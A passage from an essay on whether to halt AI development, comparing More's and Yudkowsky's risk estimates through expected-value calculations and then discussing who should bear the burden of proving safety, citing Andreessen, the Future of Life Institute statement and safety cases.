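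This supports Yudkowsky's claim that they disagree about predictions. But the chance of catastrophe decides the result only if the other figures stay in this range. If cheating and a hardware overhang mean that the halt removes none of the danger, it does more harm than good even when the chance of catastrophe is 95%. Enforcement could also cause deaths. If a treaty added one percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill two billion people, it would add 20 million expected deaths and raise the break-even point from 0.75 to 1 percentage point.

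More's doubts about AI and ageing make his verdict less secure. With a one in ten chance that AI ends all deaths, the halt needs to cut the risk by only 0.075 points. The cut on his figures is 0.05, which is still too small, but accepting either of Yudkowsky's smaller figures is now enough to reverse the result. At a one in twenty chance, the halt passes on More's figures alone. Expecting AI to be powerful but slow to cure ageing therefore weakens his case. He can't avoid this by saying that superintelligence is unlikely, because that would reduce the danger along with the benefit.

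Yudkowsky's remark also leaves out a difference in values. On Bostrom's figures, which count future people, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by about one in a billion. The 0.05 points in More's column are half a million times that. Anyone who counts future people as Bostrom does should support the halt even if they accept More's predictions, unless the halt creates another danger of extinction.

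Officials who trust neither More's nor Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction without a halt are left with a range from 2% to 95%. With More's other figures, the halt passes if that chance is above 30%, and with Yudkowsky's, it passes above 7.5%. Both thresholds fall within the range, so the officials can't tell whether to halt, and their decision depends on who has to prove what.

### Who now has to prove safety

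The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would put the whole burden on those who want a halt. In June 2023 he wrote on the website of his firm, a16z, that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he listed the precautionary principle among his enemies, called it deeply immoral, and described deaths that occur because AI was slowed down as "a form of murder".

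More had made the same complaint about lost lives, but his rule is more moderate because it permits restrictions that pass his test. If a delayed cure is murder, so is a reckless release that kills people, and Andreessen's accusation doesn't help anyone choose between delay and release. Andreessen doesn't credit More with the idea, and his list of techno-optimism's "patron saints" includes Kevin Kelly and Kurzweil but not More. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that he drew on the proactionary principle.

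The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would put the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". This is a strong precautionary rule for one technology. Its standard of proof is demanding, because developers could have good evidence of safety and still fail to convince enough scientists.

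The second condition requires public consent rather than evidence of safety, so the public could still refuse even if a developer satisfied every scientist. Under More's later versions of the principle, the public would get a hearing but not a veto. His defence of letting people make their own trade-offs works poorly here, however, because a person who declines the risk of superintelligence can't avoid it if somebody else builds one.

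In September 2026 OpenAI, which trains such systems, called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread participants wanted, but the requirement need not be as strict as the *Statement*. A developer might meet it one training run at a time, without scientific consensus or a public vote.

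How strict the rule is in practice depends on who judges the case and how much evidence they require. A company that judges its own case can approve almost anything. An outside agency would be more independent, but Max More would expect it either to block too much or to fall under the influence of the companies it supervises. The largest developers can also afford to write long safety cases that a small competitor can't, so the rule could protect them from competition whether or not it made anyone safer.
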